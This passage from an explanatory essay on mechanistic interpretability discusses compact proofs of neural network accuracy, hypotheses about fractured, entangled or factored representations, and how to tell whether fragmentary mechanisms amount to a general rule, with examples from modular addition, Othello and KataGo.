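The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and each of four unexplained parts could change that lead by up to 3. In practice the changes may nearly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where all four reduce the lead, since a total loss of 12 points would change the answer. This problem gets worse as errors pass from one part of the network to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was so large that the guarantee became useless, although the actual error was small.

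Proofs of the same kind generally gave better guarantees when they used more faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations. A vague explanation fails this test because it doesn't identify which cases the program can skip.

A guaranteed accuracy of 95 percent still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences. The errors could also be concentrated in one kind of case. Gross and colleagues found that the networks' copying was unreliable for numbers below about 7. All four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of sequences, so a network could fail on all of them and barely lower its average accuracy. To rule that out, researchers would need a separate guarantee for these rare cases.

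According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later studies extended compact proofs to modular addition and related operations, and again found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. The method is hard to use on larger models mainly because people still write the proofs by hand. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automate a related task. Their algorithms find a small part of a network and prove that it agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. This doesn't guarantee that either the part or the whole network gives the right answers.

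### Right answers from disordered networks

Two networks can give the same answers but be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce what it calls fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces also affect unrelated behaviour. This hypothesis challenges the common belief that representations improve as networks get larger.

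This hypothesis is similar to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis, but its claim about entanglement is stronger. Further training could repair a network's knowledge of chains one piece at a time if that knowledge were only fractured, but if it were also entangled, repairing the network's judgment of rings might damage its judgment of something unrelated.

Ordinary tests can miss both problems. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains the hypothesis in terms of interventions. Two networks can agree on all the data a researcher observes but respond differently when the researcher changes a cause. To find the difference, the researcher has to change something inside the network or in the process that produces the data.

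*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite tendency: when the data come from several independent processes, transformers tend to represent each process in a separate part of their activity, even if a combined representation would be more accurate. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since the earlier one is about what training usually produces and this one is about data with a particular structure. The network that adds modulo 113 is closer to the factored description. Of its 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single circle, and the neurons for each circle affect the scores mainly through that circle.

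*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) accepts the original hypothesis and looks for a remedy. It starts from Picbreeder, a project whose image-producing networks have unusually simple and regular internal patterns, and trains a second network to model that regularity and encourage it in other networks. The paper mentions a recent suggestion that representations are easier to understand than people had thought, but points out that describing a representation doesn't establish whether it is a good one. A researcher could correctly describe every piece of a representation that is only a patchwork.

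### When fragments cover the whole domain

A collection of fragments can give exact answers if it covers every case. Claude's addition, for example, uses one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. A table of 100 pairs of digits is enough to get the last digit right every time. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the two paths together give the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, though neither can add by itself. Nobody appears to have measured whether the estimate always stays within that limit.

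The two paths work only over the range where the estimate is precise enough, so they would not extend easily to longer numbers. The sum of two six-digit numbers can be almost two million, and the estimate would still have to be within 5 of it. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length because it reuses the same small table for each column and carries.

A method can also give correct answers across the whole domain for the wrong reason, as a complete table of 12,769 answers would for addition modulo 113. One way to distinguish a rule from a table is to check which errors would occur together. Changing one entry in the table makes the answer wrong for only one pair. In the rotation formula, the score depends only on a + b − c, so any change to the strengths that made it wrong about 50 + 80 would make it wrong about every other pair in the same way. The Pizza method is in between.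 Its weak cases depend on a − b, which is unrelated to the sum, and it needs several circles so that some can compensate where others are weak.

By this standard, a set of exact fragments amounts to the concept on a stated domain if the fragments cover that domain and combine in a way that follows from the rule. The network that adds modulo 113 meets both conditions, even though it uses five circles instead of one. Othello's 960 rules for legal lines could also meet them, because each rule is an instance of the same definition.

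The test could also be useful for KataGo. If its network counts liberties by passing totals around a ring, its errors should depend mostly on the ring's length and the positions of the ring's liberties. Two rings that match in both but differ in outline should produce similar errors. If the network instead has a separate rule for each familiar shape, its errors should vary with the outline, and correcting one error should do little to correct the others.
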